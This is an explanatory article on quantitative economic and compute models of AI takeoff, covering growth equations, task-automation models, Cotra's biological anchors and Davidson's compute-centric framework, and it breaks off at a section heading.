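# Quantitative Economic and Compute Models of AI Takeoff

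## What is a quantitative model of AI takeoff, and where did the idea come from?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from automating a small part of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. A quantitative model of takeoff is a set of equations that estimates how fast this would happen. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers build these models to work out whether takeoff would last months or decades, and how it would affect research and economic growth. The start and end points differ between models, so a three-year takeoff in one is not directly comparable with the same length of takeoff in another. Many models include an intermediate milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work that humans do.

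### The loop that the models share

The models differ in detail but share one feedback loop. Companies invest in AI by buying computer chips and paying researchers. Laboratories use the chips to train new AI systems, test research ideas and run the finished systems, while the researchers look for better algorithms. More computing power and better algorithms make AI more capable, so it can take over more tasks. If those tasks are part of AI research, the next improvement comes sooner. Automation in the rest of the economy raises output, and part of the extra output is invested in more chips.

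Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the shorter circuit the "core feedback loop", in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities together. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.5%. A 1% gain in algorithms then speeds up discovery by 0.4%. A low elasticity at any link reduces the effect of the whole loop, which is why so much of the argument about takeoff concerns bottlenecks such as work that only humans can do, chips for experiments, and data.

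A model of this kind produces dates (the year in which AI can do all cognitive tasks), durations (the time from 20% of tasks to 100%) and growth rates, either of AI itself or of the world economy. Extending a trend line can also produce a date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Anyone can extend that curve to find the year when the horizon reaches a month, but this assumes that whatever drove the curve in the past will keep driving it at the same pace. In a takeoff model, the pace depends on the inputs, so it falls if investment dries up and rises if AI takes over part of the research. The drawback is that the model needs many inputs, and several of them are guesses. A survey of experts doesn't need those inputs,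 but it can't show how the forecast would change if one assumption were different.

### The growth law

With only one variable left in it, the loop becomes a single equation. Let A be some measure of AI capability or efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists commonly use:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k scales that speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly it depends on the current level of A. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1, more than doubles it if p is above 1, and less than doubles it if p is below 1. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so A initially grows by 10% a year.

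| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A after nine years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 10 |

With p at 1/2, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p at exactly 1, growth is exponential. With p at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes five years, an endless series of doublings takes only ten (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on). At ten years the curve is vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity. Any p above 1 eventually leads to one, but with p at 1.1 and the same start, it takes a century.

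Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. If the equations have a singularity, they must stop holding before that time because of something they leave out, such as an upper limit on A. The curve could still fit well across many factors of ten before then, and most proponents claim only that. The value of p can also change. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the case where p is above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration", note that the elasticities behind p can fall as bottlenecks appear, so the acceleration may end.

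Ord warns that faster-than-exponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. If A instead grows at the rate A·log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Under the power law, however, all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time.

The usual account of where p comes from is an equation for the production of ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

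dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way or chasing the same result. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as many ideas in a year. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain. Steady growth therefore requires ever more researchers, with A growing λ/β times as fast as L. If λ is 0.5, β is 1 and the research workforce grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technological growth falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this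 model, with the feedback from A to new ideas well below the level that would sustain growth with a fixed number of researchers.

AI changes the equation through L. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour is no longer a headcount. It is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI software uses it, and that efficiency is A. Ord puts this product in place of L, keeps computing power constant, and gets the growth law back with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software now amounts to more researchers. Everything turns on whether λ is larger than β: with λ at 0.5, a β of 1 gives p = 0.5 and slowing progress, while a β of 0.4 gives p = 1.1 and a distant singularity. (Ord writes r for this exponent. Elsewhere in the takeoff literature r usually means λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

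Models for actual forecasts need more components than this, one of which is effective compute. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so better software counts as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

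Another is the CES function, a formula for combining inputs that can partly stand in for one another. The letters abbreviate "constant elasticity of substitution", and for two inputs of equal weight the formula is:

Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose research needs both thinking and experiments, and AI multiplies the thinking a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 266-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, however much more thinking is added, because the scarce input limits output whenever the elasticity is below 1.

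Since nobody knows most of these parameters well, modellers often run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draw a random value from each range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. This produces a spread of outcomes, which they summarize with a median or the share of runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year. The spread can be no more reliable than the ranges the modellers chose.

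### From Good's argument to a compute requirement

The idea of the loop is older than any of the equations for AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

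Good's conclusion does not follow without premises about how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to build, and his argument includes neither. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale, the second scores 1.5, and each later gain is half the previous one, giving 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the explosion.

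Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference, wrote down rates two decades later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describes a community of computer scientists, part human and part machine, with two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

Here c is the size of the community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on machine scientists. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when there are more scientists. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.1733 so that a community that stayed the same size would double computing power per dollar every four years, the pace he took as normal at the time. Once c is large, the two equations reduce to dc/dt = (a/2)·c², which is the growth law with p = 2.

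The community therefore becomes infinite at a definite date. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, a yearly budget that would buy the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price. He gives 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation again yields values about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

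Solomonoff also estimated dates. He thought hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985. After forty years of falling prices, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars in total, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about eleven more years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail, and instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over those eleven years.

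In Jones's notation, Solomonoff had set λ to 1 and β to 0, which assumes that researchers never duplicate effort and that ideas never get harder to find. These are about the most explosive settings available. His model also leaves out the economy, taking the budget as given and including no wages, output or partly automated jobs.

The economist Robin Hanson added a model of the economy, which he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds on the textbook model in which output depends on technology, labour and capital. It treats ordinary computers as a kind of capital that helps workers, and machine intelligence as labour added directly to the human workforce. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output. Once a machine worker costs less than a human one,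 the workforce grows as fast as investors buy machines, and wages fall with the price of computers.

With parameter values that Hanson calls conservative, annual growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%, cutting the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Growth jumps because labour's weight of 0.25 in his production function shifts from a human population growing by 1.5% a year to machines whose price halves every two years. If some jobs remain for humans only and keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is still only 27 months. In another version, computers take over a continuum of jobs one after another, an approach that Aghion, Jones and Jones later developed into a theory of automation and growth.

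Hanson sets the rates at which technology improves and computer prices fall, so the machines in his model do work but don't invent anything. He also tried a variant in which technology improves with production experience. In that variant, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there was no longer a steady growth rate. Hanson set the variant aside to stay conservative. This sensitivity makes it hard to use as a forecast, but it shows how much the results depend on whether technological progress speeds up further progress.

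Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the main thing missing from Hanson's model was machines smarter than humans. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that Hanson's machines are extra workers of human ability, and that none of them can invent something smarter still. He asks how much additional thinking an AI gets back if it spends its thinking on getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms for itself. He calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment".

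He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, where physicists tracked how many new neutrons each neutron led to. If that number is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago in 1942 it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The analogy helps, but a constant factor above 1 yields only exponential growth. Ord shows that a singularity also requires the time per cycle of improvement to shrink toward zero.

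Yudkowsky then describes what would happen under different returns. If most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, self-improvement stalls. If AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, growth speeds up gradually, a view he attributes loosely to Hanson. If an AI can rewrite its software or rent more servers within days, it may pull far ahead before anyone builds a new chip factory.

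There is historical evidence for each. A fixed chess program gains rating only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky concluded that no single historical curve settles the matter and that people should write their assumed returns as formulas that could be checked against past data. He left that as an open problem, so his 2013 paper made the question more precise but gave no numerical estimate.

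Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, supplied numbers by asking something more tractable: how much computation would it take to train an AI that transforms the world, and when could someone afford it? Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), estimates the requirement for 2020 algorithms with the formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

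F is the computation the AI performs for each second of its experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, about 3×10^14, and K·P^α is the number of rounds of experience that a network of that size needs in order to learn. H, the "effective horizon length", is how long each round lasts, which is roughly how long the AI must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. It is a property of the training problem and differs from the time horizon that METR measures. H was her largest uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and across that range the median training requirement rises from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the median requirement was roughly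 10^8 to 10^15 times as much.

Three of her six hypotheses used short, medium and long horizons. She based the other three on evolution, the human genome and a human lifetime, then combined all six into one weighted distribution. Projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress turned the compute requirement into dates. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

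Cotra's approach has held up better than the dates it produced. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the same blog, finds that she came close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, where later data suggest about 200%. Effective compute grew roughly 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she had assumed. Growing by eight orders of magnitude takes about fourteen years at her rate and eight at the higher one. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on.

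A gap in the model's structure matters more here than the wrong input. Cotra fixed the pace of algorithmic progress in advance, so it doesn't change even when AI is close to doing most research itself. An AI that could do half of all AI research in 2045 would not make her median of 2052 any earlier. Her model also stops when transformative AI becomes affordable, so it gives an arrival date but doesn't estimate how long takeoff would last. In 2023, Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework added feedback from automated tasks to research. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI released GATE, which models an economy whose investors decide how much to spend. The models behind the scenario AI 2027 followed that year and focused on research inside a leading AI company. In 2026, Ord, Cunningham and colleagues, and others returned to the equations to ask when the feedback loop between AI and research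 can sustain itself.

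## When does automating tasks make economic growth explode?

The growth law describes a single quantity that speeds up its own growth. But an economy contains many kinds of work, and AI would take them over at different times, so economists divide production into tasks. Automation means that machines take over a task from people. Whether growth explodes in such a model depends mostly on how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest and whether machines eventually take over every task.

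### The ceiling on output

The usual starting point is the model that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They combine a continuum of tasks with the CES formula, giving every task the same weight:

Y = (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, X_i is the amount of task i that the economy completes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the model, σ is below 1, which makes every task indispensable. One person produces one unit of any task, and so does one unit of capital (loosely, one machine) if the task is automated.

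Suppose machines do a share α of the tasks. If K machines spread evenly over their tasks and L people over theirs, each automated task gets K/α machines and each remaining task gets L/(1−α) people. The formula becomes:

Y = [α·(K/α)^ρ + (1−α)·(L/(1−α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as K grows. With unlimited machines, only the human term is left:

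Y = (1−α)^(1/ρ) · L/(1−α) = L·(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without automation, L people produce an output of L, so the factor after L is the most by which automation can multiply output. If α is 0.9 and σ is near 0, that factor is 10. People no longer do nine tenths of the tasks, so ten times as many work on each remaining task, and output rises in proportion to the output of the scarcest task. If σ is 0.5, the factor is 100, because the machines' plentiful output partly makes up for the scarcer output of the tasks people still do.

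| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, σ near 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks raises the ceiling on output a hundredfold, the next 9% raises it another hundredfold, and the next 0.9% does so again. Automating the final task removes the ceiling. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly while a person still decides which matrix to invert.

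The formula assumes that displaced people can do whatever work is left, so that a former accountant can look after patients. If they can't, the ceiling is lower. Getting close to the ceiling also takes a lot of machines. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, output reaches half the ceiling with 81 machines per person and 91% of it with 810.

### Why growth can stay steady

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to lose share of the economy to industries that improve slowly. The same thing happens in the example. With 81 machines per person, machines and people each earn half of all income. With 810, people earn 91% of it, because automated goods have become cheap and human work is still scarce. Growth then depends on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

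Further automation pushes income shares the other way, since each newly automated task moves income from people to machines. The two effects can balance. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, 1−α falls by 1% a year and, with σ at 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, and output ends up growing at the same rate. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that grows this way. The share of income going to machines rises from zero but levels off at about a third, even as the economy approaches full automation. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with the fairly constant growth rates and income shares of the twentieth century.

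But this balance requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress, or machines to improve at exactly the rate that offsets the spreading of capital over more tasks. Growth accelerates in another simulation, where other technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to hold income shares constant. Aghion and colleagues match recent American history more closely by alternating thirty-year periods with and without automation. They admit that economists don't know enough to say what determines the pace of automation, so the model shows that steady growth is possible but gives little reason to expect it to last.

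### Machines that multiply and machines that improve

Besides singularities, Aghion and colleagues consider a milder kind of explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Full automation of production leads to this kind. Output becomes Y = A·K, where K is the number of machines and A is how much one machine produces in a year, and machines can build more machines without being limited by tasks that need humans. If A is constant, output grows exponentially. If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

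Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) treats automating production as the more dependable route to fast growth. Machines that can fully replace people in production would raise growth dramatically even if they never made a discovery, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Natural resources would slow this growth but not necessarily stop it. Trammell and Korinek model this with a fixed supply of land that earns 5% of income. Long-run growth in the model equals the rate of technological progress divided by the income share of whatever cannot accumulate. Today that is mainly labour, which earns about 67% of income, and after full automation it would be land. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20% a year and stay there.

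That calculation assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land. If production needed some resource with an elasticity of substitution below 1, that resource would eventually limit output however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off. The income share of natural resources is below 5% and not noticeably rising, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight.

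Automating research alone has less certain effects. Aghion and colleagues describe fully automated research with the equation:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Here A is the stock of technology, and φ is the exponent 1−β from Charles Jones's 1995 equation. The harder new ideas get to find, the lower φ is. If φ is above zero, income becomes infinite in finite time. Past research points to a value well below zero, and AI might not change that. Aghion and colleagues compare ideas to fish in a pond, where better fishermen don't add more fish. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automated research could accelerate growth if it can run in parallel at large scale, but that growth could also stay bounded.

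A single round of partial automation permanently raises research output, but when ideas get harder to find, growth eventually returns to its old rate. Growth stays higher if automation continues. If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks every year and σ is 0.5, a fixed number of researchers achieves as much as a research workforce growing by 2% a year. With φ at −2, that sustains technological growth of about 0.7% a year instead of none. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same structure, including the ceiling, to research on AI itself.

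Growth can explode without full automation if σ is exactly 1, since enough of one task can then make up for any shortage of another. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is ½. Output then explodes if a 1% improvement in technology directly raises production by more than 0.5%. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct proof. With σ below 1, the human tasks prevent an explosion as long as the automated share of tasks is fixed below 100%.

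Aghion and colleagues also consider AI that improves itself until its intelligence explodes while physical work lags behind. Production needs physical tasks, which they consider uncontroversial, so unlimited intelligence would do little for output directly. For the economy to explode, the AI would have to improve physical work just as quickly. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants have improved modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. Economic growth did not speed up as computing did, and Aghion and colleagues take this as a sign that faster thinking may not be enough to make growth explode.

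### How complex is the work that remains?

Steady growth requires machines to keep taking over roughly the same fraction of the remaining tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into small tasks that differ in complexity, with technology automating increasingly complex ones. Whether machines keep taking over the same fraction depends, in their model, on how many very complex tasks there are.

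Suppose 10% of tasks are still too complex for machines, and the complexity that machines can handle keeps doubling. If task complexity has a thick tail, so that even extremely complex tasks are fairly common, each doubling might halve the share of tasks left to humans, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling on output rises fourfold each time, which produces steady growth. If the tail is thin, as in an exponential distribution, the same doublings each square the human share, taking it from 10% to 1% and then 0.01%. The ceiling rises a hundredfold with the first doubling and ten thousandfold with the second, which is close to an explosion.

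Wages also depend on the tail. If it is infinite and thick enough, Korinek and Suh find that there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because machines can then do anything a worker is paid for. Wages may fall even before that if automation releases workers faster than the economy accumulates capital, because too many people then compete for the remaining tasks. An economic explosion could therefore start while wages are falling.

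Trammell and Korinek are less sure about wages after full automation. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, abundant machines make human work more valuable, just as an influx of immigrants with different skills can raise existing workers' total wages. But owners of capital may also shift it from equipping workers to building robots, which lowers wages. Nobody has measured the tail of task complexity directly, so these scenarios still have no probabilities attached.

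### What American history suggests

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) quantifies the task model using US productivity data for private business from 1950 to 2023, and for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software over periods of 30 to 71 years. No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

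They set σ at 0.3 and call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". One piece of evidence for such a low value is that the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

With these inputs, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, so past growth came mostly from using machines for more tasks.

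The result depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The draft is marked as preliminary, and its results have already changed. An earlier abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points across sectors, while the March version gives 3.

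Jones and Tonetti calculate how much infinite productivity at some tasks would raise GDP today. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. If AI did half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by just under a fifth. These gains are small partly because displaced workers are assumed to do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and the capital stock stayed the same, the same equations would give a gain of nearly 50%.

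For their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output funds more research. They set φ at −2 and run the model at two speeds.

- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.
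- If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

On the slower path, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if automation is complete. If people keep the 3%, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

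In the case between those two, the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. Growth then explodes if the following number is above 1:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth rate of output

Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 for private business, which means that growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year and stays there. For computers, Φ is 2.06. The private business value is too close to 1 to show whether growth eventually explodes. If the automation rate were 2% instead of 1.7%, Φ would be about 1.1 and growth would eventually explode. By their rough formula for the timing, the explosion would still be some 400 years away, so the forecast for this century would hardly change.

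Daron Acemoglu, another economist, expects less than either path, estimating that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously each takes weak links.

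The speed of automation matters at least as much as the weak links do. In Jones and Tonetti's faster path, machines start by taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year, a pace that would halve them in 17 years. If AI and robots halved them in five years, the ceiling on output would rise 2.7-fold over that period, or about 22% a year, even with σ at 0.3. The economy could grow that fast only if it had enough machines to stay near the ceiling and displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs just as quickly.

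## How does the compute-centric framework turn compute into automated work?

Jones and Tonetti measure how fast machines took over tasks in the past and project that pace forward. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, works out the pace from computing power instead. In his framework, an AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. Takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much AI speeds up that growth. Davidson did the work for Open Philanthropy and built on the model Cotra had used for her forecast there. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute wrote the code for his equations, known as the Full Takeoff Model, and ran the simulations.

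Davidson measures takeoff from the moment AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the moment it could readily automate all of them. His central result in 2023 was that this would take about three years.

### One simulated year

The model is an economy with three sectors. As the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, one sector produces goods and services, another does research on computer hardware, and the third does research on AI software. Each has its own CES formula, much like the one in Aghion and colleagues' model, with workers, equipment and effective compute as inputs. A simulated year has four steps:

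1. Companies spend money on chips for the largest training run. That spending, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software, gives the effective compute of the run.
2. The model works out what share of tasks an AI trained with that much effective compute can do in each sector, and whether there are enough chips to run the AIs.
3. AIs do those tasks and people move to the remaining ones, which raises the output of all three sectors.
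4. Hardware research makes chips cheaper, software research makes algorithms more efficient, and a larger economy leaves more money for chips. The next year starts from these new values.

Davidson fitted the research part of the fourth step to historical data. Each time total past spending on hardware research doubles, the FLOP that a dollar buys doubles about five times. Each time total past spending on software research doubles, software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times. Automation multiplies the effect of human investment, so if automation and human investment each double the research input, the total rises fourfold. Population and general technology grow at preset rates. Investment in AI follows a fixed rule and grows faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

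Some tasks in each sector need equipment that neither people nor AIs can replace. In software research, the scarce equipment is chips for running experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that, with no extra equipment, an unlimited number of AIs that can do every cognitive task would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### From effective compute to tasks

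The second step needs a scale that links effective compute to a share of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive work therefore includes inspecting the leak and deciding what to do next. Each task's weight is the share of all pay in 2020 that people earned for doing it. An AI can "readily" perform a task if an organisation could profitably use it for that task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

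If AI automated 20% of tasks, it could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion output. Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

The upper of the two points that fix the scale is the compute required to train AGI, which Davidson puts at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. (Epoch's web version measures the requirement in FLOP at 2022 efficiency.) He took Cotra's distribution for transformative AI and raised it by one order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) because doing all cognitive tasks is a higher bar. He also cut the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. His estimate therefore has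 most of the uncertainty of Cotra's. Davidson notes that his estimate is higher than some other people's. With a median requirement near 10^31 FLOP, his simulations give a median takeoff of 1.7 years.

The lower point is the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson gets 10^32 FLOP by dividing the AGI requirement by an effective compute gap of about four OOMs. The model interpolates between the two points. If tasks were spread evenly over the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute would add another 20% of tasks, reaching 40% at 10^33, 60% at 10^34 and 80% at 10^35. Research tasks have somewhat lower thresholds, so AI that can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy may already do 40% of those in hardware and software research.

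Because the lower point depends on the upper one, widening the gap makes takeoff longer, but takeoff also starts much earlier and AI begins to help with research sooner. In Davidson's runs, shortening takeoff by two years while keeping the AGI requirement the same delayed full automation by three years.

An AI that can do half of all tasks will not replace many workers if there are only enough chips to run one copy. The model therefore counts a task as automated only when AIs could do more of it than people do. This condition rarely matters, because training an AI takes so much more computation than running the trained AI. Davidson assumes that running one AGI takes 10^16 FLOP per second. If the 10^36 FLOP training run lasts about four months, the same chips could then run roughly ten trillion copies.

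Abundant compute for running AI systems might also make up for insufficient training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. If extra runtime compute helps as much on other tasks, full automation might need a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Including this effect in his takeoff model makes his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier.

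### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

Nobody had trained an AI at either end of the gap, so Davidson used limits and analogies to estimate its size. The largest training run he cites used about 3×10^24 FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude below his AGI requirement. He judged that an AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP would still be able to do less than 20% of tasks, which makes the gap at most nine orders of magnitude.

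Evidence from language models suggests that the gap is about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000. He also extrapolated language models' scores on various tests and found that they would master some tests with about four OOMs less training compute than others. Jobs vary more than test questions do, so the spread across the economy is probably wider.

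Comparisons of brain size suggest a much smaller gap. In humans, a brain that is 10% bigger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extending that relationship to a brain ten times as big gives about 120 extra points, which Davidson considered enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. Comparing humans with chimpanzees also suggests a small gap. Humans have about three times as many synapses, and Davidson estimates that a network three times as large would need only about ten times as much training compute.

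One of the remaining two arguments is that jobs are hard to split, so an AI that can take over a fifth of the work without a major reorganisation may already be close to doing all of it, which would make the gap smaller. The other is that later tasks may need longer training episodes. If the first 20% of tasks need episodes that last seconds and the rest need episodes that last a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson settled on four but considered anything from one to eight plausible.

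Davidson acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The IQ calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond any brain that has existed, and the figure of two GPT-sized improvements is a guess. The estimate of four is a compromise between methods whose results differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Later experience has not settled the question. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists the relation between effective compute and the automated share of real tasks as one of its two key uncertainties, along with how to measure algorithmic progress.

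### From eight years to three

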